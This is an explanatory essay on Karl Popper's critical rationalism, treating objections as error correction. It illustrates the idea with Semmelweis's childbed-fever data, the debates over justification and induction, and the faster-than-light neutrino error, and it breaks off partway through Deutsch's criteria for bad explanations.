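# Criticism as Error Correction: Objections as Attempts to Solve a Problem

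## What does it mean to treat an objection as error correction?

The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) developed critical rationalism, a theory of how knowledge grows, from the 1930s onwards. Its central claim is that people learn by guessing at solutions to problems and then finding out what is wrong with the guesses. Popper thought the role of reason was to catch mistakes. He believed nobody could use it to prove ideas or even make them probable, which many earlier philosophers had seen as its purpose.

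Treating an objection as error correction means hearing it as a proposed answer to the question "what is wrong with this solution?" Suppose an engineer proposes a bridge, and a colleague objects that the piers will not survive a spring flood. His objection is true or false like any other claim about piers and floods. If it is true, the engineer has learned something her next design must account for, even if the colleague dislikes her. If she instead hears it as an attack or a vote against her, she will care about who he is and how many others side with him, and the sensible reply will be to find supporters. She might use the number of people who repeat the objection to decide which worry to look into first, but that number doesn't affect whether the piers would survive.

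Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, gave a philosophical basis for the second way of hearing it. He separated people's states of mind from the contents of their thoughts, and he counted problems, conjectures and critical arguments among the contents. The claim that Kant influenced the mathematician Brouwer is partly about Brouwer's state of mind. The claim that Brouwer's thoughts are incompatible with Russell's is about logic alone, and its truth doesn't depend on either man's state of mind. An objection is a logical claim of this kind. People will still feel attacked, but Popper's distinction implies only that the feeling has no bearing on whether the objection is right.

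For critical rationalists, a *problem* is something that current ideas or methods fail to deal with, such as a fact they cannot explain or a practical need they do not meet. A *conjecture* is an unproven guess at a solution, open to criticism. A *criticism*, or objection, is an argument or test result meant to show that the conjecture fails to solve its problem. A criticism is itself a conjecture about where the fault lies, and it can be wrong, so *refutation*, the rejection of a conjecture because of criticism, is always tentative.

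All of these rest on *fallibilism*, the view that any belief, however well tested, may be mistaken. Popper argued in his 1960 lecture *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance* that this view is no cause for despair, because the idea of error contains the idea of an objective truth that one has missed. Someone who thinks the engineer made a mistake about the piers must also think there is a truth about them.

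### The four-step schema

Popper's later writings compress the process into one line, which Popper (1972), in *Objective Knowledge*, wrote as follows:

P1 → TT → EE → P2

P1 is the problem somebody starts from. TT is a tentative theory, a conjecture offered as a solution. EE is error elimination, the attempt to find and remove mistakes, mainly through critical discussion. P2 is the problem, or more often the set of problems, that results. Popper added that where possible people should propose several tentative theories, criticise each, and follow up whichever leads to the most interesting new problem.

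P2 differs from P1 because criticism addresses a particular solution, and what it finds depends on that solution. Nobody could have asked the new question before somebody proposed the theory. Popper took an example from biology. A species has to reproduce, and some way of producing offspring solves that problem, but then parents and offspring crowd together and threaten to suffocate one another. Scattering the offspring is a solution to this second problem, which did not exist until the first had a solution. Diller (2014), in *Critical rationalism*, repeats another of Popper's examples. Henry Ford wanted to provide transport across the vast spaces of the United States, and his tentative solution was a cheap car. This created the new problem of where to find roads and parking places.

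Sometimes P2 is only P1 in another form. The theory has then merely shifted the difficulty, and Popper allowed that this can be a decisive objection to it. His first standard for judging a theory was how well it solves P1. He also suggested measuring the progress of a science by the distance in depth and unexpectedness between P1 and P2. This second standard is less clear and hard to apply, since he gave no scale for depth.

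### Childbed fever in Vienna

In the 1840s the General Hospital in Vienna ran two free maternity clinics. From October 1840 the first trained only medical students and the second only midwives, and a woman normally went to whichever clinic was admitting when she arrived. The Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis became first assistant, a teaching post, in the first clinic in July 1846. Childbed fever, an infection that follows childbirth, was killing far more women there than in the second clinic. The birth and death figures below come from Semmelweis's *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (2008), a translated excerpt from his 1861 book, and the percentages are recalculated from those figures.

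| Year | First clinic: deaths | Births | Rate | Second clinic: deaths | Births | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 237 | 3,036 | 7.8% | 86 | 2,442 | 3.5% |
| 1842 | 518 | 3,287 | 15.8% | 202 | 2,659 | 7.6% |
| 1843 | 274 | 3,060 | 9.0% | 164 | 2,739 | 6.0% |
| 1844 | 260 | 3,157 | 8.2% | 68 | 2,956 | 2.3% |
| 1845 | 241 | 3,492 | 6.9% | 66 | 3,241 | 2.0% |
| 1846 | 459 | 4,010 | 11.4% | 105 | 3,754 | 2.8% |
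| 1847 (chlorine washing from mid-May) | 176 | 3,490 | 5.0% | 32 | 3,306 | 1.0% |
| 1848 (chlorine washing all year) | 45 | 3,556 | 1.3% | 43 | 3,219 | 1.3% |

Semmelweis made some arithmetic errors. He gave the second clinic's average death rate for 1841–46 as 3.38%, but 691 deaths among 17,791 births is 3.9%. The first clinic's rate was therefore about two and a half times the second's, not three times as he claimed. For 1846 it was about four times, not five. An error in the other direction probably matters more: in bad months the hospital moved sick mothers out of the first clinic en masse and counted their deaths elsewhere, so the true gap was wider than the table shows. After these corrections, the problem (P1) remains of why so many more women died in the first clinic.

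A popular explanation blamed the atmosphere, or some wider "epidemic" influence of weather and earth. Semmelweis objected that both clinics had the same atmosphere, so if it were the cause, their death rates should have been close, and they were not. Sinclair (1909), in *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine*, adds that epidemics of childbed fever occurred in every season and in very different climates, which is odd for an effect of the weather. Sinclair also follows Semmelweis through a long series of tables on overcrowding, another suspected cause, in which months with few births were no safer than months with many. Other explanations blamed the women's own condition, such as the state of their blood or the suppression of their milk. But the day of the week determined which clinic admitted a woman, and this should have spread such conditions about evenly between the two.

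The hospital could test other guesses. A priest on his way to give the last rites walked through the clinics behind a man ringing a bell, and some thought this frightened patients to death. Semmelweis had the bell silenced, but it made no difference. The hospital cut the number of foreign students, and mortality barely changed. Women in the second clinic gave birth lying on their sides, so Semmelweis had the first clinic do the same. He had no faith in the idea and compared himself to a drowning man grasping at a straw, and the deaths continued.

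The supplement to a 2022 reanalysis, *A 21st century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, lists the rival explanations for the deaths with Semmelweis's answer to each. Against several of them (the women's fear of the first clinic, rough examinations by students, a cold corridor between the labour room and the ward), the only answer listed is that they cannot explain why washing hands in chlorine lowered the death rate. He could not have used that argument until he had tried the washing, so it oversimplifies his work to say that he crossed out every explanation but one.

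The conjecture came from an accident. In March 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, the professor of forensic medicine, died after a student pricked his finger with a knife during an autopsy. The findings in his body matched those in the mothers and newborns who had died. Semmelweis concluded that the same disease had killed them all and that matter from corpses caused it. He reasoned that the knife had carried this matter into Kolletschka, and that doctors and students coming from the autopsy room were carrying it to the women on their hands. Midwives had far less contact with corpses. Soap did not remove the matter, since the smell lingered after washing. So if a chemical destroyed it before each examination, deaths in the first clinic ought to fall.

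From the middle of May 1847 he had everyone wash in a chlorine solution. From June to December, 56 of 1,841 women in the first clinic died, or 3.0%. He wrote that this was lower than the second clinic's rate, which cannot be right, since only 32 women died there all year. But in 1848, the first full year of washing, the two clinics' rates were practically equal, which is what his argument needed. In *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, Stang, Standl and Poole (2022) used the monthly tables to calculate the first clinic's rate as 11.3% from July 1840 to October 1846 and 2.0% from June 1847 to February 1849.

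The monthly tables also support a serious objection to Semmelweis's conjecture, because the death rate had already dropped to 4.9% between November 1846 and March 1847, before anybody washed in chlorine. Semmelweis answered that another physician, Breit, held his post during those months, and that Breit and his students rarely took part in autopsies. Semmelweis, who performed them eagerly, came back on 20 March, and in April the rate was 18.3%. So those months fit the conjecture rather well, and other people in the hospital could check what he said about Breit's habits.

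Another possible objection is that the death rate only appeared to fall because the clinic moved dying women out before they could be counted. Stang and colleagues calculate that to hide a death rate like that of 1846, the clinic would have had to send away another 360 dying women in 1848, eight times the number of deaths it recorded. They judge this unrealistic, but they leave a different objection open. Frightened women tried to avoid the first clinic, and the healthier ones may have succeeded more often, which would explain part of the original gap. The size of that part is unknown because nobody recorded the women's health at admission. But it is hard to see how this would produce a sudden fall in the summer of 1847.

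And there was P2. In October 1847 the clinic admitted a woman with a discharging cancer of the uterus, to whom the examiners always came first on their rounds. They washed with soap alone between patients, because they had cleaned off the corpse matter at the door. Eleven of the twelve women then in labour died. Semmelweis took this as a refutation of his conjecture in its narrow form and widened it: decaying matter from a living body could also carry the disease. From then on examiners had to use chlorine after any contact that might have contaminated their hands. In November many women died in a ward with a patient whose knee was diseased and discharging, and he widened the conjecture again to include matter in the air. (That second step looks weaker. His reason for clearing the examiners' hands was only that the woman's genital region was healthy.)

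The new problem, P2, was what in decaying matter killed people. Semmelweis did not know, and he could not explain why some of the rabbits he had infected on purpose stayed well. About thirty years later, Louis Pasteur found an answer when he grew streptococcus bacteria from the blood of a woman with childbed fever. P1 was about two clinics in one hospital, whereas P2 was about infection in general, and nobody had reason to ask it in that form until the hand-washing had worked. The schema fits the discarded guesses less well. When silencing the bell made no difference, Semmelweis had the same problem as before, with one possible cause ruled out. Popper (1962) covers those cases too in *Conjectures and Refutations*, where he says that a failed guess makes people better acquainted with the difficulty of their problem.

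In this history, an objection was treated both as a way to correct an error and as an accusation. Semmelweis's conjecture implied that doctors, including himself, had been killing their patients. He wrote that only God knew how many women had died because of him. A commission of the medical college was going to compare the monthly deaths with a list of the assistants and students on duty, which would have tested the conjecture directly, but higher authorities stopped it. According to Semmelweis, people took such information as grounds for denouncing individuals.

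### Criticism without an experiment

The chlorine washing was an experiment, but much of the criticism in Vienna did not involve one. The objection to the atmospheric theory relied only on the two clinics' death rates and their shared location. The theory might have been true of childbed fever in general, but it did not explain why the death rates differed, which was the stated problem. Popper likewise treated tests as only one part of criticism, though a severe and important one.

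An idea can also contradict itself. Popper criticized the doctrine that people should accept only what reason or experience has proved. Nobody has proved that doctrine, so it fails its own standard, and we can see this without an experiment. Or an idea can conflict with other explanations that seem good. Maxwell (2017), in *Karl Popper, Science and Enlightenment*, points out that physicists ignore endless theories that would fit the data as well as the accepted ones, or better, because those theories patch together different laws for different phenomena. Maxwell thinks this shows that Popper's account of science gives no adequate place to the assumption that nature is unified. Whether or not he is right about Popper, rejecting theories for this reason is a form of criticism, and it eliminates far more theories than experimenters could ever test.

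Conflict with accepted explanations was also a fair objection to Semmelweis, though a mistaken one. Stang and colleagues note that to agree with him, physicians had to give up both prevailing theories of the disease, and he had no new pathology to replace them. Semmelweis also seems to have been wrong to dismiss crowding as having no connection with the deaths. When Stang and colleagues reanalysed the months in which mass transfers did not distort the figures, they found that death rates in both clinics rose with the number of women admitted. Crowding still doesn't answer P1, because in 1848 the first clinic continued to take in more women than the second, yet the gap in death rates had gone.

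An objection is open to criticism, just like the idea it is aimed at. A black swan refutes "all swans are white" only if it is a swan and it is black, and somebody may dispute either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper first assumed that reports of single observations could be certain, and could therefore conclusively disprove a general theory. By 1934 he held that scientists accept such reports provisionally, provided that others can repeat the observation. This later view is hard to reconcile with his claim in the preface to *Conjectures and Refutations* that the refutation of a serious theory is always a step nearer to the truth, since the refutation may itself be an error.

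### Where the view came from

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word "fallibilism" in the late nineteenth century. Like Popper after him, he saw inquiry as a process that corrects its own mistakes, but he kept a place for induction, the inference from observed cases to general laws, which Popper rejected outright. Popper's first published book, *Logik der Forschung* (1934; in English, *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, 1959), was only about science. It offered rules under which refutations would lead to better theories, but did not explain what makes other kinds of thinking rational.

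Popper's standard of refutability became awkward when he turned to politics. *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) defended societies that allow criticism, but experiments cannot refute a political ideal or a metaphysical theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper came to see refutability as too high a standard outside science, much as he had earlier seen proof as too high a standard within it, and he replaced it there with openness to criticism. He set out this wider view in *Conjectures and Refutations*, which bibliographies often date to 1963. *Objective Knowledge* (1972) applied the four-step schema to living organisms as well as to theories.

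Popper had an unusual following among working scientists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* names the biologist Peter Medawar, the neurophysiologist John Eccles and the cosmologist Hermann Bondi among those who acknowledged a debt to him. Popper's best-known advocate today is the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch took up Popper's account of problem-solving in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) and *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and added his own criteria for rejecting a bad explanation before testing it.

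## Why look for criticism rather than support?

Critical rationalists prefer criticism to support because of a point of logic. Suppose a theory T implies some observation O, such as the result of an experiment. Two inferences look alike:

- T implies O. O is false. So T is false.
- T implies O. O is true. So T is true.

Only the first is valid. The second fails because false theories have plenty of true consequences. Semmelweis's first conjecture, that only matter from corpses was to blame, implied that deaths would fall once everyone washed in chlorine. They did fall, yet the conjecture was false, as he concluded himself after the deaths of October 1847. The months of falling deaths could not have told him this, because his wider conjecture about decaying matter implied the same fall. (A theory usually implies an observation only with the help of background assumptions, so a failed prediction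 may be their fault. That doesn't rescue the second inference.)

A long run of successes doesn't prove that more will follow, and the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that it doesn't even justify expecting them. Every inference from past cases to future ones, known as induction, assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic doesn't guarantee this, since we can imagine nature changing its course. Experience can't establish it either, because inferring that the future will resemble the past from the fact that it always has relies on the same assumption.

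According to *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* (Norton, 2024), Popper accepted Hume's argument but recast it as an infinite regress instead of a circle. A principle of induction would be a claim about the world, so people would have to learn it from experience. For that they would need a second principle to determine when experience supports principles of the first kind, then a third, and so on without end. Popper preferred this version because he worried that opponents might dismiss a circle as meaningless self-reference, like the sentence "This sentence is false".

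Others agreed with Hume but kept induction. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach compared the scientist to a man who wants to fish in an uncharted part of the sea. He doesn't know whether there are fish, but he may as well cast his net. Norton objects that the man has something to lose if fishing keeps him from finding food elsewhere. Norton thinks Popper's response was the most rigorous of its time, but wrong. Norton himself holds that there is no universal principle of induction to justify, because the facts of each field license the inductions made there. A chemist can generalise from a few samples of a metal to its melting point because of what chemists know about elements, though a critical rationalist will ask how they came to know it.

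### Where justification runs out

Hume's argument concerns induction. The philosopher Hans Albert, who became Germany's leading critical rationalist, applied a similar argument to every kind of justification in his *Treatise on Critical Reason* (1968). Anyone given a reason for a claim can ask for a reason for that reason. The chain can go on for ever (a regress), return to a claim already used (a circle), or stop at a claim given without a reason (a dogma). Albert called this the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who said he had pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

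Suppose a physician in 1849 is asked why chlorine will keep protecting women. He answers that it has protected them since 1847. Asked why that matters, he says that nature is regular, and asked how he knows this, he says that it always has been. His argument is circular, and he could have avoided the circle only by leaving some claim unsupported or by giving new reasons without end.

Philosophers who believe in justification usually argue that one of the trilemma's three outcomes is harmless. Some say, for example, that a person in pain needs no further reason to believe he is in pain, and that stopping there isn't dogmatic. They may be right about pain, but no theory of infection follows from such a belief. For the theories that interest critical rationalists, the trilemma looks sound, and it counts against partial support as well as proof, because evidence offered as partial support needs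 support too.

### Holding every position open to criticism

If nothing can be justified, a preference for reason can't be either. Popper admitted this in 1945 and spoke of "an irrational faith in reason". His American student William Warren Bartley saw that defenders of religion could use this admission. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had already met some who argued that everybody has to start from some commitment, so faith in God is no less rational than faith in argument.

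Bartley answered in *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962) by separating criticism from justification. People often criticise a claim for lacking justification, so the two can look like one activity. But the colleague who says that a spring flood will carry away the bridge's piers is pointing out a fault in the design, not asking the engineer to prove anything. Bartley proposed that a rational person gives up justification entirely and holds every position open to criticism, including this proposal. He called the view comprehensively critical rationalism, and later pancritical rationalism.

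The rule "accept only what you can prove" can't itself be proved, as Popper had noticed. Bartley's rule can meet its own standard because people can criticise it, and have done so. The rationalist therefore doesn't need a leap of faith to begin. The British philosopher David Miller, another of Popper's students, describes the change in *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice* (2007). When someone asks "Why do you think that?", he writes, the reply is always "What is wrong with thinking that?"

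This sort of openness can be easy to achieve. Joseph Agassi, also a student of Popper's, pointed out that Talmudic scholarship is highly critical within certain bounds. Christians have debated and revised doctrine at church councils. If that is enough, nearly everyone is already a critical rationalist. Agassi wanted a way to tell effective from ineffective criticism, which Bartley's rule doesn't provide.

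Around 1970 two philosophers, John Watkins and John Post, argued that the rule defeats itself. Watkins, a colleague of Popper's, objected that Bartley could not lose the argument, because if a critic found a fault in the rule, its defender could say that this showed how open to criticism the rule was. But a rule can be open to criticism and still fail to survive it. If a critic finds a real fault, the rule is wrong and its defender must drop it.

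Post's argument is harder to answer. In simplified form it concerns two statements:

A. Every position that a rational person holds is open to criticism.

B. Statement A is open to criticism.

A applies to itself, so anyone who rationally holds A must accept B. Suppose a critic refutes B, and so shows that A is not open to criticism. Since A implies B, the critic has also refuted A. But then A was open to criticism, and B is true. So no refutation of B can succeed, which means that B is not open to criticism. Since the rational person holds B, A is false.

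Bartley replied that Post had found another paradox of self-reference, like "This sentence is false", and that such paradoxes are a problem for language in general. This is a weak defence for a view whose main attraction was that it could apply to itself. A better reply is to amend A slightly. "There is a copper coin in this drawer" is easy to test. It implies "There is copper somewhere in the universe", which no search could refute, but nobody counts that against the claim about the drawer. In the same way, a rational person can hold B because it follows from A, as long as A is open to criticism. Under the amended rule, every position a rational person holds is either open to criticism or follows from one that is. This seems to answer Post, though it gives up the claim that everything is open to criticism.

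There is also a dispute about whether the laws of logic can be criticised. Bartley himself came to exempt some basic ones, because every criticism uses them. *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* (Miller 2007) replies that using a rule to defend itself is circular and teaches us nothing, but using a rule to attack itself is legitimate. If the rule leads to its own failure, there is something wrong with it. Miller's main example is the rule behind the second inference above: if P then Q; Q; so P. Someone who believes that the Amazon is both the longest river in the world and the one that carries the most water can accept the premises "If the Amazon is not the longest river, it carries the most water" and "The Amazon carries the most water", but she will reject the conclusion that it is not the longest. Her beliefs are therefore a counterexample to the rule. However, nobody defends that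 rule, and Miller admits that his examples are far from perfect. It remains unclear whether anyone could criticise the law of non-contradiction in this way.

### Miller's case against good reasons

Bartley told rationalists to stop asking for justification. Miller goes further and claims that good reasons for a theory don't exist, that nobody needs them, and that they would be useless if they existed. He argued this in a 1983 exchange in The New York Review of Books, and his later papers give the steps of the argument in more detail.

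A good reason would have to support the theory through an argument, which is either valid or not. The conclusion of a valid argument adds nothing to its premises, so anyone who doubts the conclusion should doubt the premises too, and offering them as support assumes what is in question. If the argument is inductive, the conclusion goes beyond the premises, and Miller regards what it adds as a guess. He thinks an argument can't give its conclusion some support without proving it.

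Miller argues that a theory doesn't need support. Somebody must put a theory forward before anybody can test it, so people can use tests only to decide whether to reject it, not whether to admit it in the first place. In his view, a person who keeps a theory until a criticism succeeds is fully rational, though she is never rationally obliged to adopt it. *Popper's Critical Rationalism*, another book in this tradition, similarly holds that people may believe scientific theories without any evidence in their favour.

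The claim about usefulness goes back to Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates says that a man with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will get there as surely as a man who knows the way. A good reason doesn't make an opinion any truer, so someone who wants the truth gains nothing by adding one. But Socrates still thought reasons were useful, because he said opinions run away unless reasoning ties them down. Reasons would probably also help a traveller who had to choose between two opinions about the road.

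Miller was replying to an essay by Jonathan Lieberson, who thought that testing becomes pointless if a theory is just as conjectural after its tests as before them. Miller answered that scientists test theories to find and eliminate the false ones, which is a different aim from having good reasons to think they have done so. This seems right as far as it goes, since a proofreader can remove mistakes from a page without being able to prove that she has. Lieberson responded that he wasn't asking for proof that the method would succeed. He wanted to know whether, on Miller's view, anybody could ever rationally claim to have made the slightest progress, and Miller's answer leaves that question open.

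Some of Popper's followers side with Lieberson here. Alan Musgrave, who thinks it can be reasonable to believe a theory even if the theory itself has no justification, wrote that if Miller is right, critical rationalism is "another name for irrationalism". The article *David Miller and Rationality without “Good Reasons”?* argues that Miller's view is too radical even by Popper's standards. Popper's own words don't settle the disagreement, because in replies to his critics published in 1974 he wrote both that positive reasons are neither necessary nor possible and that a theory's record in tests can "motivate and justify" a preference for it.

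### Does criticism need proof of its own?

If support is impossible, the premises of an objection have no support either. So a refutation may seem worth no more than a confirmation.

Popper agreed that the premises are unproved, including reports of black swans. Testing such reports could go on forever, so scientists stop at the ones they can agree on. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he admitted that the accepted reports resemble dogmas, but he thought them harmless because anyone can resume testing them. Miller adds that scientists rely on observation reports, though they are not firm, because they are easy to check and replace.

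The asymmetry still holds in a conditional form. Someone who accepts that this swan is black can't consistently say that all swans are white, but someone who accepts a thousand reports of white swans can still consistently deny that all swans are white. So a report of a black swan, even an unproven one, forces people to give something up, while reports of white swans never do. This reply succeeds, but it means that a theory scientists have rejected may be true, and that tests give no more rational ground for calling a theory false than for calling it true. Lieberson thought this absurd, though Miller would accept it.

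A test sometimes relies on the theory being tested. This circularity can undermine a confirmation without undermining a refutation. Miller gives the example of using a mercury thermometer to test the law that heated metals expand in proportion to the rise in temperature. The thermometer measures temperature by the expansion of mercury, so readings that agree with the law are poor confirmation, because the law helped to produce them. But if undisputed readings conflict with the law, they count against it even though it helped to produce them too.

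### Acting on the best-tested theory

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon raised a more damaging objection in *Rational Prediction* (1981). He began with a physicist on an aeroplane who bet a stewardess that a child's helium balloon would move forward as the plane accelerated. Everyone around him expected it to move back, and he won. Salmon used the story to separate three reasons for making predictions: curiosity, testing a theory, and deciding what to do. A false prediction can be as useful as a true one for testing a theory, but it is useless to someone trying to win a bet.

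The Vienna records available to the physician of 1849 are consistent with the theory that chlorine washing protects women, but they are just as consistent with the theory that it protected them until the end of 1848 and will poison them from then on. Salmon pointed out that there are always endless unrefuted rivals like this, and that by choosing freely among them one could predict anything. Popper advised preferring the theory that has best stood up to severe tests. But he also insisted that a theory's test record describes only its past performance and implies nothing about its future performance, since otherwise he would have been using induction. Salmon could not see why such a record should guide a choice that depends on the future.

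In an earlier exchange with Salmon, Watkins had said that a person who has to choose between theories should take the better-tested one because he has nothing else to go on. Salmon replied that he could toss a coin, or take whichever theory comes first in alphabetical order. Watkins must have meant nothing else *rational* to go on, and that is the point in dispute. Popper said that no method is more rational than critical discussion. Salmon answered that if no method has a rational basis, one could also say that no method is more rational than reading fortune cookies.

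Popper had another reply, which Miller has made central to his own. In *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism*, Miller (2014) argues that people think of things to do and then use theories to criticise these proposals, rather than basing their actions on theories. Engineers can use what they know about rivers to rule out piers that a flood would carry away, but not to work out which bridge to build. So a large stock of unrefuted laws leaves people with fewer options, not with too many, as Salmon thought.

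This describes practical reasoning well, but it leaves the problem unsolved because it doesn't explain why people should criticise a medical proposal using modern medicine rather than phrenology, the old practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. Popper raised this question himself, and Salmon thought it crucial. Popper answered that people should use the critical methods that have themselves withstood criticism, which again appeals to past performance. In the Vienna case, one theory rules out washing after 1848 and the other rules out not washing, so the physician still has to choose between the theories.

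The physician can object that the rival theory doesn't explain why chlorine should turn poisonous at New Year, and that the switch solves no problem. This criticism is fair and doesn't rely on counting past successes, but it does assume that nature contains no such unexplained switches. Salmon suspected that Popper was assuming something similar. He quoted Popper's remark that a realist, someone who believes in an external world, necessarily believes in regularities, and he wondered how far this was from ordinary induction. A blog post, *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), responds that realism is itself a conjecture, which people should keep for as long as it withstands criticism. That answers the charge of hidden induction, because nobody has to infer the conjecture from observations. But it gives the physician no reason to expect nature to stay regular next year, and critical rationalists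 say that he can't have one. The two sides still disagree, mostly about whether Salmon's demand for a reason is fair.

Miller has an unsolved problem even on his own terms. In his lecture he compares two proposed headache cures, aspirin and macaroons made of mackerel and marmalade. He suspects that biochemistry rules out the macaroons even if nobody has tried them. But suppose people have tested both thoroughly, and aspirin works 99% of the time and the macaroons 2%. Then no theory eliminates the macaroons, because today's headache may be one of the 2% that they cure. Almost everyone would take the aspirin, but Miller finds it hard to say why choosing the macaroons would be irrational.

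Miller tried to use insurance to explain why a prudent person plans on the more frequent outcome. A traveller who insures a suitcase against loss can plan as if it will arrive, since the insurer will pay if it doesn't. She could instead insure against its arrival and plan as if it will be lost. Because most suitcases arrive, the first policy is much cheaper, so a prudent traveller buys it and plans on arrival. But it is cheaper only because insurers expect suitcases to go missing about as often as they have in the past, and Miller set out to do without such expectations. He had grave doubts about the explanation and invited his audience to say what was wrong with it. By 2014 he was calling decisions based on frequencies perhaps the most difficult question for his view. This is a large gap, since doctors and engineers work with frequencies every day.

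### Can a view without support explain the growth of knowledge?

People know much more now than they did fifty years ago, and they knew much more then than in 1580. The Australian philosopher David Stove, in *Popper and After* (1982), thought this too obvious to deny and argued that Popper's philosophy commits him to denying it, because if no theory is ever even probable, no knowledge can accumulate. Stove thought that Popper hid this from his readers, and perhaps from himself, by using words like "knowledge" and "discovery" without the success they normally imply. He compared this to a journalist who writes that a minister "refuted" an accusation when the minister only denied it.

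Popper used the word "knowledge" unusually, for theories that have survived criticism so far, whether or not they are true. Dykes, in *Debunking Popper*, argues that this makes "all knowledge is conjectural" a contradiction in terms, since a conjecture is by definition something one doesn't know. He adds that the statement refutes itself because it is a claim to knowledge. It doesn't refute itself, because Popper could offer it as another conjecture, and he said that even the critical method was open to criticism. The charge of contradiction is about the word "knowledge", which critical rationalists could give up without losing much.

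Stove's objection still applies after the change of vocabulary. Elimination explains why the list of known mistakes grows. The Vienna clinics learned that the priest's bell wasn't causing the deaths, which was some progress. But there are infinitely many false theories, and eliminating a few doesn't by itself bring the remaining ones closer to the truth. Critical rationalists say that new theories avoid the mistakes of the old ones, explain more and can be tested in new ways, but a theory could do all three and still be further from the truth than the one it replaced.

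In the early 1960s Popper tried to define what it means for one theory to be closer to the truth than another. Theory A is closer than theory B if A implies every true statement that B implies, B implies every false statement that A implies, and either A implies a true statement that B doesn't or B implies a false statement that A doesn't. In 1974 Miller and the Czech logician Pavel Tichý each showed that under this definition no false theory is ever closer to the truth than another false theory.

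1. Suppose A implies a truth *t* that B doesn't imply. Then A implies "*t* and *f*", which is false. B doesn't imply it, or B would imply *t*. So A has a false consequence that B lacks.
2. Suppose instead that B implies a falsehood *g* that A doesn't imply. Then B implies "if *f* then *g*", which is true because *f* is false. A doesn't imply it, because A implies *f* and would then imply *g*. So B has a true consequence that A lacks.

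Either way, A doesn't count as closer to the truth. Since most past theories were false, and many present ones probably are too, the definition can't describe the progress Popper had in mind. Logicians have since proposed better definitions, but Miller writes that there is "a long long way to go". Critical rationalists may well be right that science gets closer to the truth, but they don't yet have a satisfactory account of how it does so.

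Norton objects that the view also misdescribes what scientists do. When American biologists had to defend the theory of evolution, and climate scientists had to defend their field, they set out the evidence that supports their conclusions. Some of that evidence also counts against rival theories, so a critical rationalist can read it as criticism. But Darwin argued that his evidence supported his theory, because a false theory could hardly explain so many large classes of facts so well. A critical rationalist has to say that Darwin misunderstood what his evidence could show.

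Stove traced the trouble to deductivism, the assumption that a reason is worthless unless it guarantees its conclusion. His counterexample was someone who holds 999 of the 1,000 tickets in a fair lottery and expects to win. If a friend reminds her that she could still lose, it would be irrational for her to become less confident, because she already knew that. Her tickets seem to be an excellent reason to expect a win, even though they don't guarantee one. A critical rationalist can reply that the example assumes a fair draw, and that Hume asked how anyone could know such a thing about the future. This reply defends Popper's rejection of induction, which is about learning general facts from particular cases, but not Miller's claim that there are no good reasons at all, because even someone who grants that the draw is fair has to explain why 999 tickets are better than one.

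## What does an objection do to an idea?

The inference from a false prediction to a false theory is valid, but a theory hardly ever implies a prediction by itself. When Semmelweis predicted that chlorine washing would cut deaths, he relied on his conjecture about corpse matter, but he also took for granted that the solution was strong enough, that the students really washed and that the hospital counted the dead correctly. If deaths had stayed high, he could have kept his conjecture and blamed the students. With the background assumptions written in as B, the inference becomes:

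- T and B together imply O. O is false. So T and B are not both true.

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that when a prediction in physics fails, logic shows only that the theory or one of its background assumptions is false, not which one. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended this point to everything a person believes. Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, quote his remark that any statement "can be held true come what may" if people make drastic enough changes elsewhere. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. If people can always answer an objection by rejecting a background assumption instead of the theory, it is hard to see how criticism ever eliminates a theory.

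Duhem trusted physicists' good sense to end such disputes. That probably describes what happens, but it doesn't explain what physicists with good sense look for. Popper wanted an effect to be reproducible before anyone gave up a theory over it. Buchholz and Raidl note that he never specified what makes an effect reproducible, and a case from 2011 suggests that reproducibility wouldn't have been enough.

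### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 physicists working on OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos, particles that can pass through rock, had travelled the 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, in about 60 nanoseconds less than light would have needed. According to relativity, no particle can travel faster than light. Taken at face value, the result refuted one of the best-tested theories in physics, but few physicists read it that way, and the team asked others to help find a mistake.

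An error could have come from the surveyed distance between the laboratories, the satellite signals that synchronised their clocks, or the estimated delay in any piece of electronics between. One early suspicion was that the team had misjudged when the neutrinos it caught had set out, because CERN had sent them in pulses lasting about 10 microseconds, far longer than the 60 nanoseconds in dispute. In November CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, and the neutrinos still seemed to arrive early.

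The team had reproduced the effect, but with the same clock and cables. Early in 2012 it found that the optical cable carrying the satellite time signal to the detector's main clock was not properly attached. The signal arrived about 73 nanoseconds late, which put the clock behind and made the neutrinos look early. A smaller fault in the clock had the opposite effect. After the team corrected both faults, the neutrinos' speed agreed with that of light to within measurement error, and other detectors under the same mountain gave the same result.

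### Deutsch's three marks of a bad explanation

The cable is one of the examples in Deutsch (2016), in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*. Deutsch agrees with Duhem and Quine about the logic: an unexpected result can't show whether the theory or a background assumption was at fault. He calls this the Duhem–Quine thesis and accepts it. He rejects the further conclusion that scientific progress is therefore impossible or mysterious. Logic allows countless ways to make a set of beliefs consistent again, but people rarely know more than one good explanation of a surprising result, and often they know none. Nobody came up with a good explanation of the early neutrinos that involved new laws of physics, so the cable was the only good explanation there was. (A Bayesian would say instead that the faulty cable was far more probable than a faulty theory of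 relativity.)

This answer depends on being able to tell good explanations from bad ones. Deutsch says an explanation is bad to the extent that:

1. it seems not to account for what it was meant to explain; or
2. it seems to conflict with other explanations that are otherwise good; or
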